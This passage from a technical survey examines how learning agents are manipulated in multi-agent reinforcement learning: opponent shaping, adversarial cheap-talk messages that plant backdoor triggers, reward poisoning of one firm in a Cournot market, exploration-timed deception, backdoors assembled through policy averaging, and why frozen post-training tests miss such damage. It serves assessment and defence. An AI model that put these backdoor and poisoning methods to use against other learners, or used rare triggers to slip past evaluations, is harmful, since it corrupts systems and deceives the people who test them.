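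These guarantees have two limits, both noted by Hartline (2026) in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*. The protection can take a very long time to develop, and games that involve several moves or private information need conditions stronger than no swap regret. Most reinforcement learning environments involve several moves, so the theorem doesn't directly cover them.

Ordinary deep learning agents don't necessarily meet even the basic no-regret standard. Payoffs in matching pennies always add up to zero, so a no-regret learner would eventually have held the shaper to an average payoff of about 0, but by the end of Garcia Segura and colleagues' training runs, the shaper was winning almost every round.

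Protection of this kind can also prevent cooperation. In their prisoner's dilemma, cooperating earns a player 1 less in that round than defecting, whatever its partner does. A no-regret learner that judges each round separately must therefore almost stop cooperating. In the long run, no shaper could push the learner's average payoff much below 1, but the learner could never settle into mutual cooperation, which pays 3.

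### When influence becomes manipulation

Researchers disagree about how much of this to call manipulation. Khan and colleagues define shaping itself as acting to manipulate a partner's learning, which would include helping a partner learn to hunt stag. Hartline uses a narrower definition, calling a learning algorithm manipulable if, in some game, a player facing it can keep earning more than that player's Stackelberg value.

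Garcia Segura and colleagues' results show how much the calculation of that value matters. The table compares the shaper's average with two benchmarks calculated from the payoffs. The first lets the shaper commit only to a strategy for a single round. The second, which ignores what happens near the end of an episode, lets it commit to a rule that responds to earlier rounds, such as tit-for-tat.

| Game | Shaper's average | Benchmark for a single round | Benchmark across rounds |
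| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3.96 | 1 | 3.67 |
| Matching pennies | 0.99 | 0 | 0 |
| Chicken | 2.98 | 3 | 3 |
| Stag hunt | 3.96 | 4 | 4 |
| Prisoner's dilemma with a bonus for the shaper | 5.88 | 1 | 6 |

The figure is 3.67 because the learner can guarantee itself 1 per round by defecting. To keep a sensible learner cooperating, the shaper has to leave it at least that much, and cooperating in a third of the rounds is enough. The shaper then averages 3 × 1/3 + 4 × 2/3 = 3.67.

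The single-round benchmark would classify the game with the bonus as manipulation, even though the learner's average rose from 1.00 to 2.86. The benchmark across rounds is more sensible because it classifies only the ordinary prisoner's dilemma and matching pennies as manipulation. In both of those games, the shaper earned more than it could have earned against a learner that responded well.

But a learner can lose out without being manipulated in this sense. In Chicken without a shaper, each run settled on one player getting 3 and the other 1, and the learner averaged 2.00. A shaper that always went straight made sure of getting the 3, so the learner's average fell to 1.01, even though swerving was the right response. An assessor should therefore ask separately whether the learner ended up worse off than it would have with ordinary partners and whether it failed to respond well to the partner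 it had.

An agent's reward function doesn't show whether it is shaping other agents or whether that shaping harms them. The shapers in the ordinary prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt both maximised only their own reward, yet one badly harmed its partner and the other helped its partner. Similarly, *Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping* (Sane, Sivachandran and Paleja, 2026) proposes a way to shape what other agents believe without explicitly rewarding either deception or cooperation. It is more useful to find out whether the agent's training counted rewards that arrived after other agents had updated, and what those agents then learned.

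The case for shaping is that agents often do worse without it. Foerster and colleagues argue that self-interested agents will increasingly have to deal with one another, and that the results could be disastrous if they can't learn to reciprocate. Two M-FOS agents trained together averaged −1.01, almost full cooperation. In *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping*, Duque, Ciuca and colleagues (2026) applied a shaping method to a simulation of companies and investors facing climate risk. The method produced more total wealth than the other training methods they compared, but they had first made climate mitigation spending 70 times as effective so that the simulation posed a real social dilemma.

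The threat of exploitation may even produce the cooperation. When Weis and colleagues trained two extortioners against each other, each pushed the other into cooperating more. They got the same result without training extortioners first, by having agents play half their games against another learner and half against randomly chosen fixed strategies. Agents trained only with another learner fell back into mutual defection, as did agents told who their opponent was.

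This argument is much stronger when both agents can shape each other. A naive learner can't shape its partner in return, so whether it benefits depends on the game and on what increases its partner's reward. A developer who trains a naive learner with someone else's shaper could get the stag hunt result or the prisoner's dilemma result, and couldn't tell which from the shaper's high score alone.

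## Corrupting a learner with messages that do not affect the task

*Adversarial Cheap Talk* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) studies an attacker that can only add extra numbers to what the victim observes. Unlike the shapers in the prisoner's dilemma, which could raise or lower their partner's rewards, this attacker can't affect rewards or what happens next in the environment. Game theorists call messages "cheap talk" when sending them has no direct effect on anyone's payoffs.

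### What the attacker can and cannot change

In a cheap-talk Markov decision process, the attacker chooses a message function f. Whenever the environment is in state s, the victim observes

(s, f(s))

instead of s alone. The victim still sees everything it saw before. The function is deterministic and stays the same throughout the victim's training, so a given state always comes with the same message. The attacker can't see the victim's actions or its network's weights.

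The messages carry no new information, because f(s) depends only on s, which the victim already has. They also don't change the victim's effective environment. In Navigation, a peer could make going right the best action by going right itself, but a message function can't, because it doesn't change what any policy earns. In Mohammadi and colleagues' framework, such an attacker could not force a target policy that wasn't already the best one.

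### Learners that messages cannot corrupt

Lu and colleagues proved two limits on the attack. The first concerns tabular learners, which keep a separate estimate for each action in each observation. Cheap talk has no effect on such a learner if all its estimates start at the same value.

To see why, suppose each message in the navigation task is either red or blue. The learner's table grows from nine rows to 18, but each position always comes with the same colour, so the learner only ever uses nine of them. Those nine start with the same values as before and receive the same updates, so the messages have only renamed the rows. If the rows started with different values, the attacker could pick the colour with the worse starting estimate, and the learner would need time to correct it.

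The second limit applies to any learner that is guaranteed to find an optimal policy in every Markov decision process. Adding messages to the task produces another Markov decision process with the same best possible return, so the guarantee still holds. But it only covers the long run. Messages might still delay the learner, and a training run with a fixed budget could end before the learner recovers.

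Deep reinforcement learning usually has neither protection. A neural network uses the same weights in many states, so what it learns in one state also changes its estimates in others. This generalisation normally makes learning faster. Since messages can't hurt a learner that treats every state separately, the harm to a deep learner has to come from how its network generalises or from some other shortcut in its learning algorithm.

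### How a useless message can slow learning

A small example with invented numbers shows the mechanism. There are two states, A and B, whose correct values are 1 and −1. The learner's estimate for a state is that state's own weight plus a shared weight multiplied by the message. All the weights start at 0. Each lesson moves the weights a total distance of 0.1 in the direction that most reduces the error. (Deep learning programs often cap the size of an update in a similar way.) After one lesson in A and then one in B, the estimates are:

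| Message in A | Message in B | Estimate for A | Estimate for B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | None | 0.10 | −0.10 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.03 | −0.03 |
| 3 | −3 | 0.60 | −0.60 |

When both states come with the same message, the lesson in A mostly raises the shared weight. This also raises the estimate for B by 0.28, when it should fall, and the lesson in B then undoes most of the learner's gain in A. The learner needs about three times as many lessons as it would without messages. When the messages have opposite signs, every change to the shared weight helps in both states, and the learner makes six times as much progress.

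This harmful effect, called interference, also happens without an attacker. Fedus, Ghosh and colleagues (2020), in *On Catastrophic Interference in Atari 2600 Games*, took agents whose scores had stopped improving and trained a copy of each from the point in the game where the original got stuck. The copy could learn the later part of the game without worsening the original's play in the earlier part. The median improvement across Atari games was 25%, compared with 7.4% from doubling the network's size. In Breakout, learning about one part of the game often increased the network's prediction errors in other parts, whereas in Pong it usually reduced them.

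Lu and colleagues looked for interference in their own victims by comparing gradients, the directions in which different pieces of experience push the network's weights. They found that the adversary's messages made the gradients conflict. This fits the explanation well but doesn't fully confirm it, because a victim stuck in a poor strategy also collects different experience, which could change the gradients by itself.

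### Practising on eight million victims

To find a harmful message function, the attacker practises on simulated victims, in a method that grew out of opponent shaping. Each round goes like this:

1. The attacker makes many slightly different versions of its current message function.
2. It trains new victims from scratch with each version, which stays fixed for the victim's whole training run.
3. It scores each version by the victims' average reward over the entire run. A lower average is better for the attacker.
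4. It shifts its message function towards the versions that scored best.

This kind of trial and error is called an evolution strategy. It treats a victim's training run as a black box, so the method is the same however long the run is, though longer runs take more compute.

For Cartpole, a simple balancing task, Lu and colleagues trained 8,388,608 victims in two hours on four V100 GPUs, or more than 1,100 per second. Their main text gives 1,024 rounds, or 8,192 victims per round, but an appendix lists 2,049.

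So the attacker needs very little access to the real training run but a great deal of preparation. It has to know the task and roughly how the victim learns, or its simulated victims won't resemble the real one.

### What the victims learned

Lu and colleagues tested the messages on four tasks: Cartpole, where the victim moves a cart to keep a pole upright for up to 200 steps; Pendulum, where it has to balance a pendulum vertically; Reacher, where it moves a robot arm to a target; and Breakout. The messages slowed the victims' learning or made it fail. They report the returns only as curves, so it is hard to compare the size of the damage between tasks.

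The project page for *Adversarial Cheap Talk* (2023) has animations of the damaged victims. In Cartpole, the victim learned to balance the pole but often hit the edge of the track before the 200 steps ended. In Pendulum and Reacher, it learned to spin. These strategies are recognisable but suboptimal, so an observer might well attribute them to poorly chosen settings or an unlucky seed.

Average reward over the whole run is an incomplete measure of harm, because a victim that learns slowly but ends with a good policy can score the same as one that learns quickly but ends with a mediocre policy. An assessor should also look at the reward at the end of training.

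Lu and colleagues also reversed the attacker's goal to create an "ally", which searches for messages that raise the victim's average reward. Victims learned better with an ally than without one. The ally gave them no new information, so it must have helped by putting information they already had into a form the network could use more easily, like the opposite-signed messages in the example.

### Planting control during training

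In another experiment, the attacker aimed to steer the victim after training. It used one message function while the victim learned and another once the victim's policy was frozen. Lu and colleagues optimised the two functions together, scoring them by how well the trained victim carried out the attacker's goal. The attacker had only one attempt to steer each victim with the second function, without access to the victim's weights or any earlier trials of that function on it.

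After the switch, victims in Cartpole moved the cart to a place the attacker had chosen, victims in Pendulum held the pendulum at a different angle, and the arm in Reacher went to a yellow circle instead of the blue one it had learned to reach. With the original messages, the victims generally seemed to do their normal task well. The messages are the trigger for a backdoor, which is more flexible than one that produces a single fixed action because the attacker can keep adjusting the messages as the victim moves.

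In the invented example, a learner trained with messages of 3 and −3 comes to rely on them, and nearly all of its estimate of 0.60 for A comes from the message. If the attacker then sends −3 in A, the estimate drops to −0.54, although the state hasn't changed. This suggests that an attacker can prepare a victim for later control by sending it messages that help it learn. An improvement in the victim's training score therefore isn't evidence that the message channel is safe.

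Some of this control might have been possible without preparation, since a network that takes messages as input could respond to strange ones however it was trained. Lu and colleagues ran ablations, which remove one part of a method at a time, to measure each message function's contribution separately. The results support their view that the messages sent during training helped create the control.

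### Why learning on the job worked less well

Lu and colleagues also compared their attacker with one based on robust adversarial reinforcement learning (RARL), in which an adversary learns alongside its victim. The RARL adversary updates its messages during the victim's training, so it can change the message for a given state. The cheap-talk attacker cannot do this, yet it did more damage.

One reason is that the cheap-talk attacker has a different objective. An adversary updated online learns to lower the victim's reward under the victim's current policy. Early in training, that policy is close to random and earns little reward to take away. Later, a message that confuses the victim can also train it to stop relying on messages. The cheap-talk attacker is scored on the whole training run, so it can favour messages that do little harm at first but make learning harder. LOLA similarly differs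 from a naive learner by accounting for its effect on the other agent's learning.

The RARL adversary also has to learn everything within one victim's training, while the cheap-talk attacker starts with a function already trained on thousands or millions of earlier victims. The comparison therefore doesn't separate the benefit of a longer horizon from the benefit of far more practice. Whichever matters more, a participant that starts learning when the run starts is probably less dangerous on this channel than one that someone prepared in advance.

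### Larger learners and later work

The experiments understate the danger in one respect, because a real co-learner with a message channel can usually do more than the cheap-talk attacker. Its messages can depend on past events or on things the victim can't see, and it can also act in the environment.

In other ways they may overstate it, because an attacker can practise on millions of victims only if each one takes little compute to train. *Discovering What You Can Control* (Liu, Cheng and Bogdan, 2026) reports that training one agent on a simulated robot task took about 27 minutes on a single processor core. At that rate, 8,388,608 victims would take about 430 years of one core's time, which is expensive but within reach of a large organisation. That many training runs are out of the question for a learner as large as KataGo, so the attacker would have to hope that messages found on far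 smaller learners still worked.

Small tasks also have few inputs, so a few extra numbers can make up a large share of the network's input. Liu, Cheng and Bogdan show that this share can matter by adding irrelevant inputs to simulated robot tasks without changing the rewards or transitions. In a version of Reacher with six real inputs, agents had an average score of 925 with those inputs alone, 748 with six irrelevant ones added and 12 with 50 added. The score of a walking robot with 24 real inputs did not fall with 50 irrelevant ones added, but it did with 100.

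These experiments had no attacker, and the extra inputs varied independently of the state. Such inputs would slow down even a tabular learner by splitting each state into many observations. Cheap talk can't do this because it doesn't vary independently of the state. For the same reason, Liu, Cheng and Bogdan's filter, which keeps only the inputs that an agent's actions affect, would presumably let cheap talk through. Still, the results suggest that a handful of messages might matter less to a learner with thousands of useful inputs, unless the attacker chose them very well.

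An assessor can't treat a useless channel as suspicious in itself, because ordinary tasks have many of them. In *On Lottery Tickets and Minimal Task Representations in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Vischer, Lange and Sprekeler (2021) found that agents could learn Cart-Pole from two of its four inputs, the pole's angle and its angular velocity. A simulated walking robot needed only 11 of its 22 inputs.

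Attackers with limited access have since planted backdoors in physical robots, though they could do more than a cheap-talk attacker can. Rathbun and colleagues used their malicious simulator, which can override a victim's actions, to train a small wheeled robot to cross an intersection. The trigger made the real robot accelerate and crash into another robot. *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* (2026) studies an attacker that can alter only the camera images in a small part of a robot's training data. Unlike a cheap-talk attacker, this one can hide part of the real scene.

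Most later research on message channels has attacked agents that had already finished training. Standen, Kim and Szabo (2026), in *Finding the Weakest Link*, alter messages between trained agents and identify the most vulnerable message, agent and moment. *Safety of Latent Communication in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) comes closer to poisoning. It corrupts the learned links that language models use to pass internal representations to one another, in one case by training the links on data that was 10% poisoned. The language models stay frozen, so replacing the corrupted link would remove the damage. There seems to be no published test of whether cheap talk can corrupt a large model while it is learning.

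## How corruption spreads when several agents learn together

Five learners share an environment with a peer that an attacker controls. In each round, each of the six agents goes left or right. A learner gains 3 for matching the peer and 1 for each other learner it matches, and loses the same amounts for mismatches. By default everyone goes left, so each learner earns 7.

If the peer switches to right for good, a learner that stays left earns 4 − 3 = 1, while a learner that switches alone earns 3 − 4 = −1, so no learner switches. The peer could have forced a single learner to go right, but with several learners, each stays left because the others do.

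Suppose a faulty reward signal makes one learner go right. For each of the other four, going right is worth 3 + 1 − 3 = 1 and staying left is worth −1, so they switch too. Once they have switched, going right earns the first learner 7, so it will keep going right even after someone fixes the fault.

The damage can also outlast the attacker. If a normal peer that always goes left replaces the attacker, each learner earns 1 by going right with the others and would earn −1 by being the only learner to go left. The group therefore stays on the right, earning 1 each instead of 7, even if all five keep learning. Further training with an ordinary partner tended to undo the damage in Navigation, but it doesn't here because each learner is part of the others' effective environments and they all learned the same bad policy.

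All going right is a Nash equilibrium for the learners, meaning that none of them can do better by changing only its own policy.

### Moving a whole market through one firm

Yao, Cheng and colleagues (2025) showed in *Single-Agent Poisoning Attacks Suffice to Ruin Multi-Agent Learning* that an attacker can move the group by falsifying the rewards that one agent sees, even when the game has no second equilibrium for the group to tip into. They studied strongly monotone games. In these games, when the agents move away from any point, the combined change in their incentives pushes back against the move. This guarantees a single Nash equilibrium, and many learning algorithms converge to it.

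One example is Cournot competition, in which firms choose how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises. In Yao and colleagues' version, a firm's profit is its output × (9 − 0.05 × total output). With ten firms, each produces 16.4 and earns 13.4 at equilibrium.

The attack works like this, using a smaller shift than in their experiments:

1. The attacker chooses a shift, say 5. It wants the victim to believe that its best output is always 5 less than it really is.
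2. It slides the victim's true profit curve 5 units to the left, then lowers it until its peak touches the true curve.
3. After each round, it reports the victim's profit from this false curve. Every other firm sees its true profit.
4. The victim cuts its output, which raises the price, so the other firms expand. Their expansion lowers the victim's best output further, and it cuts again.

Solving for the new equilibrium gives:

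| | Normal output | Output under attack | Normal profit | True profit under attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Victim | 16.4 | 7.3 | 13.4 | 6.3 |
| Each other firm | 16.4 | 17.3 | 13.4 | 14.9 |

The victim's output falls by 9.1, almost twice the shift, because the other firms' reactions amplify the effect. Those firms gain from the attack, so a competitor would have a motive to carry it out.

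The attacker has less and less to falsify as the firms' outputs settle. At an output of 7.3, the true and false profit curves both give 6.3. If the victim tried 12.3, its true best response, it would earn 7.5 but see a reported profit of only 5.0. The false reports therefore matter only when the victim explores, and an auditor who checked the victim's rewards late in training might find almost nothing wrong.

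Yao and colleagues proved that the total falsification grows more slowly than the number of rounds, T, against any algorithm that converges to the equilibrium at a polynomial rate. Against the fastest algorithm they consider, it grows no faster than T^(5/6). The attacker must know the victim's reward function but not the other agents', and in some games the shift must be small enough for the game to keep a single equilibrium.

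Experiments tested the attack on markets of 10, 50 and 100 firms, with 20 simulations per setting and a shift of 10. The firms learned with MD-SCB, an algorithm that uses only the profit from each output it tries. In every market, the firms settled away from the true equilibrium.

The displacement was smaller in larger markets. Yao and colleagues see this as agreement with their theory, in which the guaranteed minimum displacement shrinks as firms are added, but a more likely explanation is that firms can't produce less than zero. A shift of 10 would push the victim's output below zero in each market, so it presumably stopped at zero, and it had further to fall from 16.4 in the smallest market than from 1.8 in the largest. Solving the attacked game without limits on output gives a displacement of almost twice the shift in all three markets. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that large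 groups are safer.

### Why fast learners are easier to corrupt

False reports differ most from the truth while the firms are far from the shifted equilibrium. Learners that converge quickly reach that equilibrium sooner, so the attacker has less to falsify. Slower learners also take smaller steps, which limits how far each false report can move them.

Yao and colleagues express this trade-off with a convergence rate α. Without an attack, the squared distance from equilibrium shrinks at least as fast as T^(−2α). They prove that MD-SCB still reaches the true equilibrium if the total corruption grows more slowly than T^(1 − α). Their attack succeeds with corruption that grows no faster than T^(1 − 2α/3). Nobody knows whether an attack can succeed with corruption between those limits.

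The table applies these formulas to the three learning rates tested. The second column shows the factor by which the number of rounds must grow, under the guarantee, to cut the squared error to a tenth.

| Step size in round t shrinks as | Extra training for a tenth of the error | MD-SCB withstands corruption below | The attack needs at most |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| t^(−0.5) | 100 times | T^0.75 | T^0.83 |
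| t^(−0.7) | About 2,200 times | T^0.85 | T^0.90 |
| t^(−0.9) | 10 billion times | T^0.95 | T^0.97 |

In the ten-firm experiment, the fastest setting did need the least corruption. But the guarantees suggest that gaining robustness this way requires a very large sacrifice, and few developers would accept the tradeoff in the last row.

### What a competitor can do with its own output

Yao and colleagues' attacker corrupts data, but a competitor could also shift the market through its actions alone, by committing to a high output. If one of the ten firms always produces 50, the most the rules allow, the other nine learn to produce 13 each. Each of the nine sees its profit fall from 13.4 to 8.5, while the committed firm earns 32.5. The Stackelberg value measures this advantage of commitment.

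The competitor has less control than someone who edits rewards. It moves all the other firms together, so it can't single out one victim. It also has to keep producing 50, because the market returns to normal if it resumes normal learning. The displacement may not cause lasting harm. If the nine firms stop learning when each produces 13, and a normal firm producing 16.4 replaces the competitor, the nine earn 30.3 each because their low output keeps the price high.

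*Corrupted Learning Dynamics in Games* (2024) gives a more general reason why a peer usually can't let its interference fade. It studies players who depart from an agreed learning algorithm while everyone still sees accurate rewards. In two-player zero-sum games, average play approaches an equilibrium if the players' total departure grows more slowly than the number of rounds, and the remaining gap is roughly the total departure divided by the number of rounds. An attacker that controls only its own behaviour must therefore keep departing from the algorithm to hold average play away from equilibrium in these games.

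### Small moves timed to mislead

Very little misbehaviour can be enough to corrupt a victim that learns only from the rewards of the actions it tries. Tang, Abdelgalil and Poveda (2026), in *The Deceptive Bandit Problem*, studied an attacker that changes only its own exploratory actions, using a leaked signal about the victim's exploration.

The victim learns by making small random changes to its action and seeing whether its results improve. Suppose producing slightly more would raise its reward by 1 and producing slightly less would lower it by 1. When the attacker finds out that the victim is about to try more, it makes a move that lowers the victim's reward by 3. When the victim is about to try less, the attacker makes the opposite move, which raises the reward by 3. The victim's reward therefore falls by 2 when it produces more and rises by 2 when it produces less, so it learns to produce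 less.

In general, the victim's estimate of how its action affects its cost becomes:

estimated effect = effect of its own action + c × Γ × effect of the attacker's action

Here c is how strongly the attacker responds to the signal, and Γ measures how closely the signal tracks the victim's exploration. The size of the exploratory moves doesn't appear because the victim divides by it to get its estimate. Smaller moves by both players therefore produce about the same displacement, although learning takes longer.

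Tang and colleagues simulated two players dividing demand between two shared resources. The attacker received a noisy signal in 75% of rounds. Averaged over 300 runs, the victim's demand on the two resources moved from about 0.67 and 2.00 towards a new equilibrium of 0.48 and 1.44. At that equilibrium, the attacker's cost is about 1.15 lower than normal and, by the paper's cost formula, the victim's is about 0.8 higher.

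Their main analysis has two players. With more players, the attacker would distort only its chosen victim's estimate, but the other players would then adapt to the victim, as the firms did in the Cournot market.

This attack causes harm through behaviour alone, but it needs information that an ordinary peer may not have. The attacker could get that information from a predictable random seed or from an environment that lets it see the victim's move before choosing its own. In the simulation, delaying the signal by one round stopped the attack. Redrawing the victim's exploratory move after the leak, or randomly reversing it, also worked.

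### Why attacking each learner separately misprices the attack

The same kind of correlation can mislead agents in offline learning, where they learn from a fixed dataset. *Reward-Poisoning Attacks on Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, McMahan and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with the following game, where each cell gives player 1's reward and then player 2's.

| | Player 2 takes action 1 | Player 2 takes action 2 |
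| --- | --- | --- |
| Player 1 takes action 1 | 3, 3 | 1, 2 |
| Player 1 takes action 2 | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

The attacker wants both players to take action 1 and doesn't need to change anything, because action 1 is already a dominant strategy. It earns each player 1 more than action 2, whatever the other player does.

But suppose the dataset has 100 rounds. Both players took action 1 in ten rounds and action 2 in another ten. In 40 rounds, player 1 took action 1 while player 2 took action 2, and in the remaining 40 they did the reverse. An attacker who looks only at player 1's actions and rewards would calculate an average reward of (10 × 3 + 40 × 1) / 50 = 1.4 for action 1 and (40 × 2 + 10 × 0) / 50 = 1.6 for action 2. To put action 1 ahead by 0.1, the attacker would have to change the recorded rewards by a total of 15. Doing the same for player 2 would bring the total to 30, although the attack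 doesn't require any changes.

That calculation assumes, as Wu and colleagues do, that learners can see each other's recorded actions. A naive learner sees only the averages and would choose action 2. For such learners, the separate calculation is correct, and an unlucky dataset misleads them without any tampering. A peer that could anticipate a learner's moves might create such a dataset using only legal actions, much as Tang and colleagues' attacker does.

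When the target action isn't already dominant, Wu and colleagues' attacker edits the rewards until that action beats every alternative by a margin, whatever the other learners do. Each learner's best action then no longer depends on the others, so the chain of reactions in the Cournot market can't interfere with the attack. The attacker can find the smallest edits with a linear program, and doesn't need to know which algorithm the learners use as long as they never choose a dominated action.

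In the worst case, the size of the attack needed for this guarantee grows in proportion to n × A^(n − 1), where n is the number of learners and A is the number of actions each has. With two actions each, that factor is 4 for two learners and 5,120 for ten. The data must also cover every combination of actions, or some learners may not adopt the target.

*Data Poisoning to Fake a Nash Equilibrium in Markov Games*, a follow-up by Wu, McMahan and colleagues, shows how an attacker can make the target the only Nash equilibrium of a two-player zero-sum game. This is enough for the attacker and requires less than making the target a dominant strategy.

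Both attacks change data, but a peer can sometimes make a target action dominant by how it behaves. In the game with five learners, if matching the peer were worth 5 instead of 3, going right would earn at least 5 − 4 = 1 and going left at most −1. The peer could then move the whole group without first getting any learner to switch. With a reward of 3 it can't, because the four other learners together affect each learner's reward more than the peer does.

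### When changing only actions or only rewards fails

Even an attacker with much more access can't force every target efficiently. *Efficient Adversarial Attacks on Online Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Liu and Lai, 2023) studies an attacker that sits between the agents and the environment and can replace the agents' actions, their rewards or both. An attack counts as efficient and successful only if the total tampering and the number of departures from the target both grow sublinearly.

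Such an attacker must almost never interfere while the agents follow the target policy, or its total tampering would grow with every round. The agents therefore almost always receive their true rewards for following it. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1 and one agent's true reward for following the target policy is 0. Neither a substitute action nor a false reward within that range can make the alternatives worse than 0, so the agent has no reason to prefer the target policy. Liu and Lai used this idea to prove that, in some games, action-only attacks fail, as do reward-only attacks that stay within the original range.

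Changing only actions or only rewards works only in some settings. Changing actions is enough if every state has a joint action that is worse for all the agents than the target behavior, because the attacker can use that action to punish any agent that departs from the target. Changing rewards is enough if the rewards for the target behavior are high enough that the attacker can penalize departures with lower ones.

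An attacker that can change both actions and rewards has an easier method. When an agent chooses any action other than the target one, the attacker substitutes the target action and reports a reward of 0. This works without knowledge of the game, provided the target actions give every agent a positive reward.

A peer can't replace another agent's actions, but it can use its own to punish a victim for departing from the policy the peer wants it to learn. The peer in the matching game did this by watching the victim and withholding the match. Even with punishment, no peer can make a learner strictly prefer a policy that already earns the lowest possible return. If the punishment works, victims stop departing from the policy and the peer rarely has to punish them. Assessors should therefore examine logs from early in training, especially the peer's moves just after a victim tried something else.

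### Teams and populations that learn from shared experience

An attacker can also hide in a cooperative team, because every learner makes some random moves. *Model and Method*, a 2022 NeurIPS workshop paper, presents an attack that interferes with how agents choose their exploratory actions, subtly enough that the other agents mistake it for ordinary exploration. The learners store the resulting experience and train on it, and the paper reports that this significantly harmed the teams.

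An attacker that controls one teammate can corrupt a learner through that teammate's behaviour. In Garrido-Merchán's cooperative game, a learner prefers the action that leads to a payoff of 4 until its partner chooses the better action about 55% of the time. A partner that has learned the better action but still moves at random 70% of the time chooses it in only 53% of rounds. It can therefore keep the learner from changing its preference just by exploring for too long. A developer who logs exploration rates would notice 70% late in training, but might miss a smaller excess, which could be enough in a more finely balanced game.

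An attack on the environment can reach many learners at once. In *Poisoning the Well*, Bector, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained an attacker to change how a grid world responds to its learners' actions. The attacker summarises the behaviour of all the learners in a single average, so the same attacker can handle populations of different sizes. They tested it on learners in separate copies of the world and on groups that shared both a world and a neural network.

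If learners share a network, a peer could affect all of them by manipulating one, even though it can't change the environment for everyone. Suppose five agents contribute equally to the network's training data and only one meets a malicious partner. If the partner corrupts 15% of that agent's experience, it corrupts 3% of the network's data, which is the injection rate in Liu and colleagues' main backdoor experiments. All five agents might then learn the backdoor, although four never met the partner. This would be less likely if the network received a label for each agent, as in one of Bector and colleagues' groups, because it could learn a different response for each.

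### Backdoors that arrive in pieces

Some learners exchange policies instead of experience. *Cooperative Backdoor Attack in Decentralized Reinforcement Learning with Theoretical Guarantee* (Gao, Zou and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack on agents that train separately and then average their action probabilities. Several malicious agents each hide one piece of a backdoor in the policy they share. Each policy looks less suspicious than one containing the whole backdoor, and averaging puts the pieces together.

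Averaging agents' policies can build up a backdoor over repeated rounds. Suppose one agent in ten always takes a bad action after a trigger and the others never do. After one round of averaging, every agent takes that action 10% of the time when the trigger appears. The honest agents never encounter the trigger in their own training, so nothing in that training penalizes the response. If the malicious agent keeps submitting its original policy, the figure rises to 19% after the second round and about 90% after 22.

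Gao and colleagues tested their method on the Atari games Breakout and Seaquest, where the trigger lowered the agents' scores about as much as a TrojDRL backdoor did. They report this result only as curves. Their theoretical guarantee is weak. It bounds the difference between the assembled policy and the intended one by a constant, 2LB, where L measures how sharply the policy changes between similar states and B is an upper bound on the size of the states the agent perceives. Two sets of action probabilities cannot differ by more than 2 on this scale, so the guarantee rules nothing out once LB reaches 1.

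Corruption spreads here through shared policies, which an attacker that can only take actions in the environment can't use. Several malicious training partners might still each teach part of a backdoor, so that each behaves less strangely, but Gao and colleagues' results don't show whether a learner would combine what the partners teach the way averaging combines policies.

A team can also fail when only one member has a backdoor. *BLAST* (Fang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes an attacker who retrains one agent from an already trained team by altering its observations and rewards. A particular sequence of movements by an enemy unit then makes that agent behave in ways that lead its clean teammates into mistakes. The teammates' policies never change, so replacing the corrupted agent should restore the team, whereas the five learners who had all learned to go right would lead a replacement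 to learn the same bad policy.

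## Why tests after training miss the damage

After training, developers usually freeze the policies and score each agent with partners it has not met. Assessors can use the same set-up to test a suspected attacker, by measuring how well its partners perform, or a suspected victim, by measuring how well it performs itself. Testing the attacker this way can't reveal harm to learning, because the frozen partners don't learn. That harm can show up when assessors test the victim, but they often miss it.

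### Testing the attacker

Let V2(θ1, θ2) be the victim's return, where θ1 and θ2 are the parameters of the attacker's and the victim's policies. While the victim is learning, θ2 depends on how the attacker has behaved. A small change in the attacker's policy therefore has this effect:

total effect on the victim's return = ∂V2/∂θ1 + ∂V2/∂θ2 × dθ2/dθ1

The direct effect, ∂V2/∂θ1, is what the attacker does to the victim's score while the victim's policy stays the same. The rest of the attacker's effect comes through learning. It is how far the attacker shifts the victim's parameters, dθ2/dθ1, multiplied by how sensitive the victim's score is to those parameters. Freezing the victim makes dθ2/dθ1 zero, so only the direct effect remains.

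Kim, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *A Policy Gradient Algorithm for Learning to Learn in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, derived a similar split for an agent's own return over several rounds of learning. Part of their formula covers the agent's influence on its peers' later updates, and that part is zero if the peers' learning doesn't depend on the agent. *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (2024) makes the same point about parallel episodes, where an agent's actions in one episode can affect the others only through the updates of the naive learners it plays with.

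A game from Kim and colleagues' paper shows how misleading the direct effect can be. Agent 1 picks a number x, its opponent picks a number y, and the opponent pays agent 1 the product xy. Suppose y starts at 1 and the opponent takes one learning step of size 0.1, which moves y to 1 − 0.1x. If x is 10, the opponent loses 10 when frozen at y = 1 but nothing after the learning step.

In that case the frozen test overstates the harm. It can also miss harm that lasts, as in Navigation. Without the position bonuses, the victim's returns there are:

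| | Playing with the ordinary partner | Playing with the attacker |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Victim trained with the ordinary partner | 50 | −50 |
| Victim trained with the attacker | −50 | 50 |

Testing the attacker with frozen, normally trained partners gives only the top row, where the drop of 100 ends when the attacker leaves. The lasting damage is the fall from 50 to −50 in the ordinary-partner column, and measuring it requires a victim that has trained with the attacker.

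A partner that plants a backdoor may look harmless in a frozen test, unlike the attacker in Navigation, which at least looks hostile. Liu and colleagues used a trigger of four no-ops in a row (steps in which the player does nothing), which hardly affected clean players. When they had an agent play the trigger against a normal opponent in Surround, the average return moved by less than 0.25 points as triggers rose from none to 30% of play, while a backdoored victim's return fell from 9.0 to 0.7. Nearly all the harm therefore came from what the victim had learned.

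### Testing the victim

Testing the victim after training checks the policy that was damaged, but only in the states that the victim and its test partners reach together. Suppose one episode in 10,000 reaches a state where the damage shows. A test of 120 episodes then has about a 1.2% chance of revealing it, and raising that chance to 95% would take about 30,000 episodes.

Attackers can deliberately choose rare conditions as triggers. *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space* (2024) studies "in-distribution" triggers, which could happen in normal operation but almost never do. A filter that rejects impossible observations would let them through. Another player's legal moves are a natural source of such triggers.

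Averaging scores can hide damage even when a test triggers it. If a victim scores 100 with eleven partners and 0 with the twelfth, its average is still about 92, which could easily seem normal.

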